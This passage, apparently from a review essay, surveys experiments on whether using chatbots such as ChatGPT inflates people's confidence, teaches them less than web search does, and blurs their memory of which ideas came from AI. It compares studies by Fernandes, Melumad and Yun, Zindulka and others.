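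Utz did not assign people to see the AI one way or the other, so her results can't show cause. People who think highly of their own minds may try more features. Her surveys also measured a settled opinion, whereas the experiments measured people soon after they used an agent. Still, if an AI's human manner kept people from overrating themselves in daily life, she should have had a reasonable chance of seeing it.

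### Judging whether one could explain something

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether asking a chatbot increases the illusion of explanatory depth, which is revealed when people lower their self-ratings after trying to explain something.

Researchers gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zips work. ChatGPT-4.5 had written a detailed explanation for each in advance. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned these explanations. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group read nothing. Students then rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, wrote their explanation and rated it.

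Ratings fell furthest in the ChatGPT group, by 0.54 points more than in the group that read the same text and 0.90 points more than in the group that read nothing. The 0.54-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 1.03 points. The ChatGPT users also wrote shorter explanations than the readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that their explanations were less accurate.

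A larger fall in the students' ratings could come from a higher first rating, which would mean that asking ChatGPT had inflated their confidence. It could also come from a lower second rating. In that case, ChatGPT may have left their confidence unchanged but reduced what they learned, so that they discovered more gaps as they wrote. Their shorter and less accurate explanations make this second possibility plausible. In both cases, the students expected to explain more than they could.

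Both groups read the same text, so the wording of the explanations can't account for the difference. But the ChatGPT users typed a question before they got the text, and they knew ChatGPT had produced it. Asking may have made them feel they had done something, much as searching seems to. Knowing the source may have made them read less carefully, since they could always ask ChatGPT again. The simplest version of the fluency explanation does not fit well, because reading a text that is already on the screen is easier than asking for it.

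An undergraduate thesis at the University of New Hampshire (2026) reports two studies that seem to show the opposite. The first had 223 college students, and the second had 290 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. In both, a random half used ChatGPT to find the answers to some questions, while the others considered the questions without help. Everyone then saw new questions on unrelated subjects, and the people who had used ChatGPT were less confident that they could explain the answers.

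Fisher and his colleagues had used much the same design with a search engine and found that searchers became more confident about unrelated subjects. ChatGPT may have had the opposite effect because its explanations show people how much a good explanation contains. In Mattes and Pieschl's experiment, people became less confident when they saw the marking scheme for their answers, and a thorough reply from ChatGPT could have a similar effect. But Fisher's searchers also read good explanations, so this can't be the whole reason. People also do more of the work themselves when they use a search engine than when they use ChatGPT, and they may give themselves credit for it.

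Neither explanation has much support yet, because the New Hampshire studies had no group that used a search engine. The two sets of experiments were also run about ten years apart, with different people. If the New Hampshire studies had included a search group, its confidence might have risen as searchers' confidence did in 2015, stayed the same or fallen too.

The lower confidence may be more accurate, since people normally overrate their ability to explain things. Testing this would require raters to score explanations of the new subjects.

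The Chilean and New Hampshire results also conflict less than they seem to. A student who asks ChatGPT about zips and then rates how well she could explain one is judging what she has just read, but if she rates how well she could explain why cloudy nights are warmer, she is judging what she already knew. She may feel ready to explain the zip but less sure about the weather, because she has seen how much there was to say about zips.

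### Judging one's score on a test

The best-known result concerns how people performed while they had a chatbot. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, which many American law schools use to select students. For one question, people had to identify what is implied by the argument that a lie detector is worthless because it can be fooled. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, was available beside each question, and people had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, guessed how many of the 20 they had got right.

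The ChatGPT users scored 12.98 on average but guessed that they had got 16.50 right. In earlier research by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.45. According to the abstract, scores improved by three points and people overestimated them by four, but both differences are about 3.5.

The comparison with Jansen's participants could not show whether ChatGPT had caused the overestimate, because the two groups were in separate studies. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 452 people, some of whom used ChatGPT while others worked without AI. They promised everyone a bonus for guessing their own score accurately, in case people in the first study had lacked a reason to think about their scores.

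| Second study | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average guess of own score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (0.5 = chance) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without ChatGPT, which raised the average score by 3.6 points and the average guess by 3.5. So the study gives no evidence that the chatbot made people worse at estimating how well they had done. Aalto University's title, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

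The researchers removed 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly, which weakens the comparison. People who rush a test alone probably score badly and may also overestimate themselves more, so leaving them out could have made the group without AI look better at judging their own scores than they were. A rushed person with ChatGPT could copy its answers and score about as well as anyone else.

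A bonus for accuracy did not remove the overestimate. People with ChatGPT overestimated by 3.8 points with the bonus and by 3.5 without it. The bonus was only 50 pence, and the second study had no unpaid group, so this comparison is a weak test of whether people could judge themselves better if they tried.

The last row of the table shows sensitivity, or how well people knew which answers to doubt. This is more useful than the total. Sensitivity was not much better than chance and about the same in both groups. People look more sensitive on easier tasks, and ChatGPT users got more answers right, so they could have slightly poorer insight despite equal sensitivity.

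### Whose ability did they overestimate?

In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues also asked people, before and after the test, how they would do without ChatGPT and how ChatGPT would do without them.

| Score out of 20 | Guess before the test | Guess after the test | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Own score without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (Jansen's participants) |
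| ChatGPT's score alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

People answered 20 questions with ChatGPT's help and thought they had got most of them right, but they did not rate their unaided ability at logic any higher than before. If they were taking credit for ChatGPT's answers, as Ward found people did with Google, the guess in the second row should have risen. The question is not a perfect test, because some people may have repeated their earlier guess to be consistent. The guess may also have been too high all along, but comparing it with Jansen's results can't settle this because the participants were different people.

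They overestimated ChatGPT by about 4 points, a little more than they overestimated themselves. The averages for ChatGPT are slightly unreliable because some people must have typed numbers above 20. But the 22 highest scorers, whose answers show no sign of this mistake, still estimated ChatGPT's score at 18.0 on average after the test.

In the study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on the chatbot, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. About three-quarters of the nearly 12,000 messages were close copies of the questions. Someone who copies every answer gets the same score as ChatGPT, so if she thinks ChatGPT got 17 right, she will think she did too. Much of participants' apparent overrating of themselves may therefore come from overrating ChatGPT.

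The overestimate also depends on the model. The version of ChatGPT in the study got about 68% of the questions right. If a better one got 17 out of 20, the same people's guesses would look well calibrated, even though they knew no more about themselves or about which answers to check.

About an eighth of participants described ChatGPT as a partner, using phrases such as "we did this". They guessed the highest scores, 18.2 on average, but scored about the same as everyone else. These 31 people were guessing a joint score, so their high guesses don't necessarily mean they thought highly of themselves. The result may therefore be compatible with Hamilton's experiments, which might suggest that treating an agent as a person keeps people modest.

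### Did the Dunning–Kruger effect disappear?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves the most, while those who do best may underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT, although the averages from their first study do not appear to show this at a glance.

| Group by actual score | People | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
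|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The weakest group still overestimated itself by the most. But a table like this can produce the pattern by chance alone. Some people are in the lowest group because they were unlucky, and their guesses reflect their usual ability more than their bad luck. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that tries to separate skill from luck. It treats each person's results as

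expected proportion correct = Φ(skill)

guessed proportion correct = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

where Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Bias is how far people in a group tend to overrate themselves. Noise is how poorly they can tell their own skill level. When noise is 1, a weak person and a strong person shift their guesses by the same amount on the skill scale. When it is greater than 1, it pulls everyone's guess towards the middle, so weak people overrate themselves a lot and strong people much less, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

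The model estimated a bias of 0.23 and noise of 1.78 for Jansen's participants, who had no AI, and a bias of 0.45 and noise of 1.01 for the ChatGPT users.

| | Gets right | Guess without AI | Guess with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker person (skill −0.5) | 31% | 44% | 48% |
| Stronger person (skill 0.5) | 69% | 66% | 83% |

Without AI, the weaker person overestimates her performance by 13 percentage points and the stronger one underestimates hers by 3. With ChatGPT, the weaker person overestimates by 17 points and the stronger one by 14. The pattern disappears in the sense that the stronger person becomes overconfident too, and neither judges herself more accurately.

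The second study gave a similar but less clear result. The noise was 1.53 without AI (95% interval 1.18 to 1.96) and 1.13 with ChatGPT (0.93 to 1.36). The intervals overlap, and the ChatGPT interval is compatible with a small Dunning–Kruger effect. The estimated bias was slightly lower with ChatGPT (0.63) than without it (0.75). This is the reverse of the first study, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

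With ChatGPT, skill also made little difference to scores. In the first study, everyone in the three higher groups scored from 14 to 16, since most people were submitting the same chatbot's answers. The researchers suggest that the AI may have made participants equally skilled and equally unaware, which need not mean that it removed the effect. A test taken with ChatGPT can't show whether people who reason badly on their own would know it.

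People who said they knew more about how AI works overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-reported knowledge accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. People who overrate their scores may also overrate their technical knowledge. Robin Welsch, a researcher quoted by Aalto University, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use these systems well. The correlation fits that view, but it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them overconfident.

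### Judging one's own creativity

People may also think better of themselves by comparison with a chatbot, without using it. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny ran eleven experiments with 6,801 people in total. They varied whether participants believed that the same joke, story, poem or picture came from generative AI or from another person. Those who thought AI had made it were more confident in their own ability to do the same kind of thing, whether the work was good or bad, and this could make them more willing to try.

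Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison, the habit of judging one's own ability against someone else's. A person who hears a friend tell a dull story may feel like a good storyteller. Many people think AI is less creative than humans, so work labeled as AI-made gives them a low standard to compare themselves with. The effect was weaker in fact-based tasks, where people think AI is at least as good as they are.

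The experiments always compared work credited to an AI with work credited to a human, so they can't show whether the AI label raised people's confidence or the human label lowered it. The researchers mostly asked people to rate themselves relative to others, which suits an explanation based on comparison, but ratings of absolute ability gave the same result.

The explanation might also apply to the New Hampshire studies. If people believe ChatGPT knows more facts than they do, comparing themselves with it should make them feel less knowledgeable, just as comparing themselves with a better storyteller makes them less confident in their own storytelling. That would explain why ChatGPT lowered confidence in those studies while AI-made jokes raised it. None of the researchers tested both kinds of task with the same people and the same chatbot, so this is only a guess that fits both results.

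### The results side by side

| What people judged | Study | Compared with | Result | Web-search group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own thinking, memory and ability to find information | Hamilton and colleagues, first experiment | Search engine | Higher after using the search engine, not after using the agent | Yes, but the agent probably predates ChatGPT |
| The same | Hamilton and colleagues, second experiment | Plainer agent; thinking alone | Possibly lower after using a humanised agent | No |
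| The same | Utz | Users who see AI as a tool | No significant difference for users who see it as a social actor | No |
| Ability to explain what they had asked about | Aslanov and Felmer | Reading the same text; reading nothing | Largest fall after explaining | No |
| Ability to explain unrelated things | University of New Hampshire | No tool | Lower after using ChatGPT | No |
| Score on a test taken with ChatGPT | Fernandes and colleagues, second study | Same test without AI | Overestimate of 3.8 points, against 3.9 without AI | No |
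| Score they would have got without AI | Fernandes and colleagues, first study | Own guess before the test | Unchanged | No |
| Own creative ability | Reich and Teeny | Same work with a human label | Higher when the work had an AI label | No |

Only the first row of the table includes people who used a search engine, and the agent in that row was probably not built on a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT. The table therefore can't show whether ChatGPT makes people overrate themselves more or less than Google does. The closest direct comparison is in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), which describes experiments where people felt they had learned less after using ChatGPT than after using Google.

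Apart from the rows on creative work, the results in the table may seem to conflict because people were judging different things. When they judged something separate from what they had just done with the tool, such as their memory, their knowledge of unrelated subjects or their unaided test scores, their ratings did not rise and sometimes fell. The signs of overrating appeared when people judged a subject they had just asked about or a test they had taken with ChatGPT's help, and on the test, people without AI overestimated just as much. This pattern rests on a few studies with different measures, so one large experiment in which the same people made both kinds of judgement could overturn it.

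The chatbot's design may also matter. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways for a chatbot to work with students and found that how accurately students judged their own understanding depended on which one they used.

If a student revising with ChatGPT becomes less confident about subjects she hasn't studied, that may do little harm, since it could lead her to study them. Overconfidence about the subject she has just asked about is riskier, because she is likely to stop revising it.

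## What do people learn from a chatbot compared with a web search?

Stopping revision too early does a student more harm if she has also learned less from a chatbot than she would have from a search engine. Most experiments on AI and learning can't show whether people learn less from chatbots than from search engines, because their comparison group had no tool. Fewer experiments gave one group a chatbot and another a search engine. In most of those, the people who searched did better afterwards, but several of the differences could be due to chance, and in one experiment the AI group did better.

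### Advice for a friend

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) is the largest direct comparison, with 10,462 people in seven online and laboratory experiments. Participants learned about a practical subject, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either ChatGPT or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice on it for a friend. Writing advice tests more than a quiz does, because participants have to decide what matters and put it in their own words.

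People who had learned from AI summaries felt less invested in the advice they wrote than people who had searched the web, and their advice was sparser and less original. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

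To check whether ChatGPT and Google had given people different facts, the researchers showed both groups the same facts, either as one summary or spread across separate links. In another version, everyone used Google, and some people saw an AI overview while others saw ordinary links. In a third, the chatbot put live web links beside its summary. In all three, people who read a summary came away with shallower knowledge. Melumad argues in *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search* that this shallower knowledge is the trade-off for the ease of reading a summary. Links beside a summary help only people who open them, and few people did so in Agarwal and Sen's experiment with AI overviews.

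Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more deeply when they find and combine sources themselves, which a summary does for them. The version with identical facts is good evidence for this, because the two groups differed only in how they received the facts.

The chatbot users also said that their knowledge was shallower, and the independent ratings suggest they were right.

The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and with this many participants even a slight difference can be statistically significant. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that the researchers paid participants and that the pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice. People who actually have a garden to plant might be more willing to read past the summary.

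### Reasons for and against

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend who worried that the mineral nanoparticles in some sunscreens might harm his health. For 20 minutes, 44 students researched the question with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and 47 with Google. They then wrote a recommendation without notes. The researchers counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as the possibility of inhaling the particles from a spray. Students also rated three kinds of mental load from 1 to 7.

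| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant points mentioned (out of 7) | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Load from the difficulty of the subject | 3.16 | 4.43 |
| Load from how the information was presented | 3.00 | 3.96 |
| Load from making sense of the information | 3.14 | 4.79 |

Students who researched a sunscreen with ChatGPT found the work easier in every respect than students who searched the web, but they gave fewer reasons for their recommendations. The difference in the number of reasons was about 0.7 standard deviations, though neither group wrote much. The ChatGPT users did not all reach the same conclusion, although the researchers had expected them to. Of the 44 ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen, compared with 24 of the 47 who searched. The others in each group either advised against it or stayed neutral.

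The effort of making sense of the information may explain only part of the gap in reasons, although Stadler and colleagues conclude that it explains all of it. The estimated effect that ran through effort was 0.15. The effect that remained after accounting for effort was larger, at 0.19, though it was not statistically significant. The experiment also did not give both groups the same facts, and ChatGPT may have left out some of the seven points. It used GPT-3.5, which answered from its training and could not search the web at the time.

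Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, used a similar task with a newer model and found no difference. They randomly assigned 194 people to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or a search engine built for the study. Each person researched one debated topic, such as whether governments should ban bottled water or whether students should wear school uniforms. They listed arguments for and against before and after researching it, then explained their own position.

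The chatbot users did about as well as the searchers, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse. They listed 2.77 new arguments on average, and the searchers listed 2.58. The chatbot users' explanations scored 2.82 out of 4, and the searchers' scored 2.85. The two groups also gave almost the same ratings for how much they had learned, unlike the participants in Melumad and Yun's experiments.

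Familiarity may explain why the sunscreen and bottled-water results differ. Most people have heard arguments about school uniforms, so they can write a reasonable explanation after reading very little. Few have heard arguments about nanoparticles, so their explanations depend on what they have just learned. The newer model may also have covered its topics more fully, and the researchers report that both tools supplied enough information.

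This is not strong evidence that the tools teach equally well. The researchers chose a sample that could detect a moderate difference but would often miss a small one. They also changed how they counted arguments after seeing that most people didn't repeat their earlier ones. Chatbot users spent longer on the research, about eight minutes compared with about five and a half for searchers.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

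In the diary study by Mittal and colleagues, people learned about nutrition and meal planning for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google. They then took a 17-point test that included writing a breakfast plan. The Google group averaged 12.86 points and the ChatGPT group 11.62. The paper doesn't name the version of ChatGPT.

The gap is about half a standard deviation, but the reported p-value of 0.069 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.14, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Many people also dropped out, more from the ChatGPT group than the Google group. The people who stayed for all eight days may therefore differ between the groups, which could move the averages in either direction.

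Two of the nine multiple-choice questions account for much of the gap. One required people to interpret the label on a flavoured yogurt. From before the study to after it, the share who got this right fell from 64% to 57% in the ChatGPT group and rose from 62% to 95% in the Google group. Several ChatGPT users had written in their diaries that they wanted to see real labels, and at least one checked the advice against products in the pantry. On the other question, which compared animal and plant protein, 21% of the ChatGPT group and 57% of the Google group were right. Testing nine questions one by one makes a chance result more likely, but the diaries offer a plausible explanation for the yogurt result.

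In their diaries, the ChatGPT users had described far less browsing, judging of sources and checking than the Google users. The groups also took away different things. Forty-seven percent of the ChatGPT entries mentioned something ready to use, such as a meal plan or a grocery list, compared with 6% of the Google entries. General principles appeared in 66% of the ChatGPT entries and 97% of the Google entries.

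One ChatGPT user asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate a balanced meal should contain, and the chatbot replied with a meal plan and offered to write a grocery list. A Google user who asked much the same thing found a dietitian's blog that gave the recommended share of calories from each. The meal plan is more useful for tonight's dinner, but someone could use the percentages to plan next month's meals. Mittal and colleagues don't claim that such differences in the answers caused the gap in scores, and their study couldn't show that they did.

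### Remembering the work

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students in Sydney half an hour to complete three short C programs. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 had ChatGPT (GPT-4.5) and 26 had Google with its AI features turned off. Everyone then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered them again two days later.

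| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their own code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Time spent on the three programs | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The ChatGPT group produced better programs but remembered less about them. The gap in recall was about 0.7 standard deviations immediately afterwards and slightly more after two days. Because the gap hardly changed, the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

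Time could be part of the reason, since the Google group spent almost eight minutes longer with the material. Recall per minute was about 2.5 percentage points for the ChatGPT users and about 2.2 for the Google users. This comparison favors the faster group, because some questions covered general programming that students may have already known. Students could use the eight minutes they save to study the code, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they did.

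People who wrote the code themselves also have an advantage on the recall questions, because someone who has typed a loop and corrected it twice will probably remember it better than someone who pasted it. That difference in memory is real, but it does not show that the ChatGPT users would write a worse program next time, because the researchers did not ask anyone to write another without help.

Two papers from a team in Quebec found smaller gaps in memory. In *Chatbot Memory* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2025), 59 people wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what environmental threats sea turtles face. One group could use the web but no AI, and the other used Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and could check its answers on the web. On a surprise test afterward, the web group got 49.0% right and the chatbot group 45.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

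In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026) reported figures of 50.6% and 43.3% among 56 people, again not a significant difference. The 2026 paper builds on the 2025 one, so the two results aren't independent. With fewer than 30 people in each group, an experiment will usually miss any gap smaller than about half a standard deviation, and the 2026 gap is a little over a third of one. The researchers say they have only weak evidence that the groups remembered equally well.

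In the 2026 paper, 17 of the 27 chatbot users checked at least one answer on the web, and they scored 51.2% on the memory test, about the same as the web group. The ten who never checked scored 29.8%. In both groups, people who visited more websites remembered more, and people who pasted in whole answers remembered less. Web searchers pasted a complete answer for 49% of the questions and chatbot users for 58%, which may be one reason the two groups had such similar results.

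People chose whether to check or paste, so these correlations don't show cause. Someone interested in sea turtles will probably both visit more sites and remember more.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues tested how well people remembered their own writing. Fifty-four people wrote essays with GPT-4o, with a search engine or with no tool, while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded electrical activity from their scalps. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups. Searching the web therefore did not seem to impair recall on this test. The EEG recordings also suggested that the ChatGPT users were the least mentally engaged.

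Milan Stankovic and colleagues published a comment questioning the study's small sample and EEG analysis, among other things. With 18 people per group and signals from dozens of electrodes to compare, some differences are likely to appear by chance. People may also have shown less brain activity only because they were doing less writing. Marois and colleagues object to the memory test, because quoting a sentence exactly is a narrow measure of what someone has learned. A person who can't quote her essay may still be able to explain its argument.

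None of these comparisons with web search tested people more than two days after they studied. André Barcaui's randomised trial, *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject with either ChatGPT or traditional methods. The ChatGPT group got about 58% right and the other group about 69%, which suggests that a learning gap can last for weeks. But the trial had no web-search group, so it can't show whether people who had used Google would have remembered more than the ChatGPT users.

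### An AI tool that taught more

Benjamin Lira and colleagues found the opposite in *Learning Not Cheating* (2025). They had people practise writing cover letters, some with an AI tool that produced a high-quality example and others with different kinds of help. Everyone later wrote a letter unaided. According to a summary in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), the people who had practised with the AI tool put in less effort during practice but then wrote better letters than those who had used web search or received personal feedback from human editors.

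This seems to conflict with the idea that less effort always means less learning. A likely explanation is that cover letters are unusually easy to learn from a good example. They have a standard form, and someone who compares her own clumsy draft with a well-written version of it can see what to change. A web search can also turn up sample letters, but they will be about someone else's career.

Lira and colleagues' test also differed from the others because it asked people to produce something new, whereas Kosmyna and colleagues asked people to recall what they had produced. Someone who couldn't quote any of the AI's letter might still have learned to open a letter with the job instead of their childhood.

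### What decides the outcome

| Study | AI tool | What people did afterwards | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT; Google's AI overviews | Wrote advice | Web search |
| Stadler and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Gave reasons from memory | Web search |
| Mittal and colleagues | ChatGPT, version not named | Took a test on nutrition | Web search, but possibly chance |
| Bergh and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Recalled their own programming tasks | Web search |
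| Marois and colleagues, both papers | Phi-3, with the web available | Took a surprise memory test | No clear difference |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | GPT-4o | Quoted their own essays | Web search |
| *Search or Chat?* | GPT-5 mini | Listed arguments on familiar topics | No clear difference |
| Lira and colleagues | AI writing tool | Wrote a new cover letter | AI tool |

The model matters less than one might expect. A better chatbot would probably fill some gaps in the answers, such as missing facts about nanoparticles or the lack of real food labels. But it would still combine the information for the user, and Melumad and Yun found that chatbot users gained shallower knowledge than web searchers even when both groups had the same facts. GPT-4.5 was far more capable than GPT-3.5, but students who used it remembered less than those who used Google.

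Whether the person or the tool combines the information seems to matter most when the person has to understand something new from several sources. People using a search engine have to do some of the combining themselves, unless they paste in the first answer they find, as many of the searchers in Quebec did. Chatbot users can also choose to combine sources themselves. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a mixed approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem or draft an answer, then search the web to confirm the facts and revise the draft. The Quebec participants who checked the chatbot's answers did something similar. Checking may help people learn because they read about the subject a second time, in someone else's words, and it may also protect them from wrong answers.

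Practice seems to matter more when people are trying to learn a skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied how much each request cost, and people asked more often when requests cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Scores earned with the AI also overstated people's own skill at the puzzles. People who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for help. The researchers' statistical model allows for differences in starting ability, but it can't rule out every other difference between people. The study also had no web-search group.

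The cover-letter writers had AI help too and still improved. One difference is that they could use a good letter as a model for the next one, whereas the answer to a logic puzzle helps little with the next puzzle. The order of the work may matter as well. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had to come up with their own ideas before consulting a chatbot had no advantage at first but gained the most on a later task done without help.

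No experiment has yet varied both how people receive the facts and whether they first write their own explanation. Researchers could give everyone the same facts, as a summary or as separate sources, and then have half of each group write an explanation before seeing anyone else's. A test some weeks later, without any tool, would show whether writing first makes up for having read a summary. The test should ask people both to explain the subject and to apply it to a new case, because the experiments so far suggest that a tool can help with one and not the other.

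## Do people remember what came from AI and what was their own?

The learning experiments mostly measured whether people remembered the facts, but where a fact came from also matters, because it affects how much a person should trust it. Someone who finds out that her chatbot gives bad advice about food can only reconsider the advice she remembers getting from it. A student who has to declare which parts of an essay came from AI relies on the same kind of memory.

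### Working out where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the main account of how people judge where a memory came from in a 1993 paper, *Source Monitoring*. Because memories don't include a record of their source, people infer it from perceptual detail (the sound of a voice, the look of a page), context (where they were, who else was there) and traces of their own mental effort. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio rather than television.

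Most judgements about where a memory came from are quick. In their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe a slower kind, in which someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People usually check this carefully only when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more mistakes if they were distracted when they learned something or have to judge its source in a hurry.

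People can mistake something they only thought of for something that happened. After hearing "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", many remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it. They can also make the opposite mistake and remember someone else's idea as their own. Psychologists call this unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia.

### Claiming other people's ideas

Brown and Murphy devised the standard test of unconscious plagiarism in 1989. People in a group take turns suggesting ideas, such as new uses for a brick. Later, each person tries to write down only their own ideas, but some of the ones they list came from other people.

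Perfect and Stark (2012) reported two experiments of this type in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, and fewer than 30 students completed each. Students suggested ideas in groups of four, then thought of three ways to improve some of the ideas, pictured others and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. The table shows how many of other people's ideas the average student claimed as their own, out of 12 of each kind.

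| Other people's ideas claimed, out of 12 | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pictured | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Improved | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Perfect and Stark propose that people mistake ideas they have improved for their own because improving an idea takes much the same thinking as having one, and so leaves similar memory traces. Picturing an idea leaves visual traces, which are easier to tell apart from those left by inventing one. In their earlier experiments, students who pictured ideas that somebody else had improved did not claim more of them as their own, so the extra detail was not the cause. Paying people to avoid plagiarism did not remove the effect.

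*The generation effect* (2007) combined 86 studies and found that people remembered material they had produced themselves better than material they had only read, by 0.40 standard deviations. But McCurdy, Leach and Leshikar (2017), in *The generation effect revisited*, note that this benefit is reliable for the content and inconsistent for details such as the source. So someone who rewrites another person's suggestion in her own words may remember the suggestion better and still forget whose it was.

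People can plagiarise from a computer as well as from other people. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle. They then plagiarised substantially more than the people in Brown and Murphy's experiment. The tasks differed, though, so the computer may not have contributed to the difference.

### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, applied this research to chatbots in a preregistered experiment with 184 people in the United States and Britain. For each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, participants listed five ideas in one to three keywords each, then gave a sentence explaining each idea. They came up with the ideas alone for half of the problems and took them from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for the other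 half. They also wrote the sentences alone for some problems and took them from the chatbot for others, so every participant worked in all four combinations.

About a week later, the researchers showed each person their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, people said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether the idea and the wording were each their own or had come with AI support, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the study was about memory. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

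| Idea | Sentence | Recognised the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| Chatbot | Own | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Own | Chatbot | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

Zindulka and colleagues found that, compared with doing everything alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when people wrote up a chatbot's idea and 86% lower when a chatbot wrote up theirs. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 95% fall in the odds is a smaller fall in the chance of being right. People who did everything alone were right 92.4% of the time, so their odds were 92.4 ÷ 7.6, or about 12.2 to 1. Odds 95% lower are 12.2 × 0.05, or about 0.6 to 1. People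 who wrote up a chatbot's idea therefore had a 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 38%, chance of being right, which is worse than the 50% they would get by tossing a coin.

People did worse than chance, so they must have been making the same mistake repeatedly. They nearly always recognised the sentences they had written, but in roughly six cases out of ten they took the chatbot's idea for their own. Something similar happened when Perfect and Stark's students improved each other's ideas. The memory test did not show the ideas, so people had only the sentences to go by.

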